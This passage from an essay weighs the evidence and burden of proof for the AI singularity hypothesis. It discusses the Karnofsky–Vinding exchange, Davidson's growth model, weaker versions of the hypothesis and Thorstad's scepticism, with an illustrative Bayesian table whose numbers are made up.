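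Karnofsky conceded the point about the sections. He also strongly agreed that the slowdown matters, but said he and the reports he relied on had already acknowledged it. The growth models in those reports allow for ideas getting harder to find, so he thought Vinding needed a more specific, quantitative argument. His largest concession was that he would have written his whole series very differently if insights per person had held up and growth hadn't slowed. As things were, evidence about AI raised his probability above even odds, "but not dramatically above".

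Vinding also conceded that the slowdown by no means rules out an explosion, and that it doesn't decisively undermine Hanson's argument for a new growth mode. He wasn't sure what Karnofsky meant by a "super-high" burden of proof, but thought his own reasons created a fairly high one. He suspected their main disagreement was about hardware. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, seemed to be ending, and supercomputers had been improving more slowly for years. He asked why anyone should expect an explosion in computing power despite this.

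Vinding's "fairly high" burden of proof and Karnofsky's "not super-high" one are closer than the wording suggests. Karnofsky's estimate of 5% to 10%, based on economic trends alone, means he needs evidence from AI research with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 19 to reach even odds. Vinding could call that fairly high and Karnofsky could call it manageable without disagreeing about any number. They disagree about whether AI research provides that much evidence.

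The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, much faster than Vinding seems to have expected. But much of that growth came from buying more chips, so his doubt about hardware could still prove right once spending levels off.

### Defending a weaker hypothesis

Proponents can also reduce the burden of proof by claiming less. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Davidson and his co-author, offers a weak version of the hypothesis, but it also defends the strong version with evidence about progress in machine learning and a model of the conditions under which growth would be fast.

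By default, the model assumes that doubling computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. One critic objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and training, while copies of an AI system are identical. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to choose from weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava might do roughly as much as a few researchers, but answered that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and be "a literal groupthink factory". An explosion would need very large numbers of copies, so the case for the strong version depends heavily on the model's assumption.

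Other defenders have given up the most dramatic claims. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable", but still defends the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety. In the comments on Harris's *Summary*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested another intermediate version, in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. That would take growth of about 26% a year, slightly below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

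These weaker claims need less evidence, and Thorstad doesn't have to deny them. In a footnote, he sets weaker economic claims apart as highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Retreating to the weaker claims therefore defends concern about AI, but it doesn't answer his objection to the strong version.

### Who owes the proof

Neither the reply nor the atom calculation gives sceptics a general duty to prove that an explosion won't happen. They can give it a low probability without knowing which alternative will happen, just as people can doubt that a particular horse will win without naming the winner.

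But a sceptic does need evidence for very confident claims. Thorstad writes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial", although he admits that others may disagree. Someone who starts with the 2.8% from the earlier example and ends at 0.1% needs evidence of about 29 to 1 against the hypothesis. Thorstad offers his other four reasons, from bottlenecks to the falling productivity of research, as evidence. All of the 29 to 1 has to come from those four, because the prior already includes the growth-rate objection and he can't count it twice.

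No evidence could persuade someone who gave the hypothesis a probability of zero. Greenblatt suspected that many economists reject explosive growth in roughly this way, because the premise strikes them as crazy. Thorstad avoids this mistake by allowing that the hypothesis is physically possible. But he told Sevilla to defer to the sceptical economic literature, which reflects a consensus that can change. By 2026, Charles Jones was calling faster growth from automated intelligence "distinctly possible".

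A sceptic should also be able to say what would count as enough evidence. RobertM, a commenter on Harris's *Summary*, complained that Thorstad's argument doesn't make this clear, and asked what could convince a sceptic short of the explosion itself.

The comparative approach suggests looking for observations that the hypothesis predicts and its closest rival doesn't. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled shows why this matters. The table compares three possibilities, again with made-up numbers.

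| Possibility | Prior | Chance of seeing the pace double | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardly speeds up its own development | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| AI speeds it up for a while, then progress slows | 37% | 80% | 77% |
| The singularity hypothesis | 3% | 90% | 7% |

The finding is strong evidence against the view that AI hardly speeds up its own development, and it more than doubles the probability of the singularity hypothesis. But most of the probability that view loses goes to a temporary acceleration, which predicts the finding almost as well. Evidence that progress keeps speeding up after spending on chips levels off would support the singularity hypothesis much more strongly, because a temporary acceleration makes that unlikely. If such evidence were 50 times as likely under the singularity hypothesis as under the other two possibilities, it would raise the hypothesis's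 probability from 7% to about 79%.
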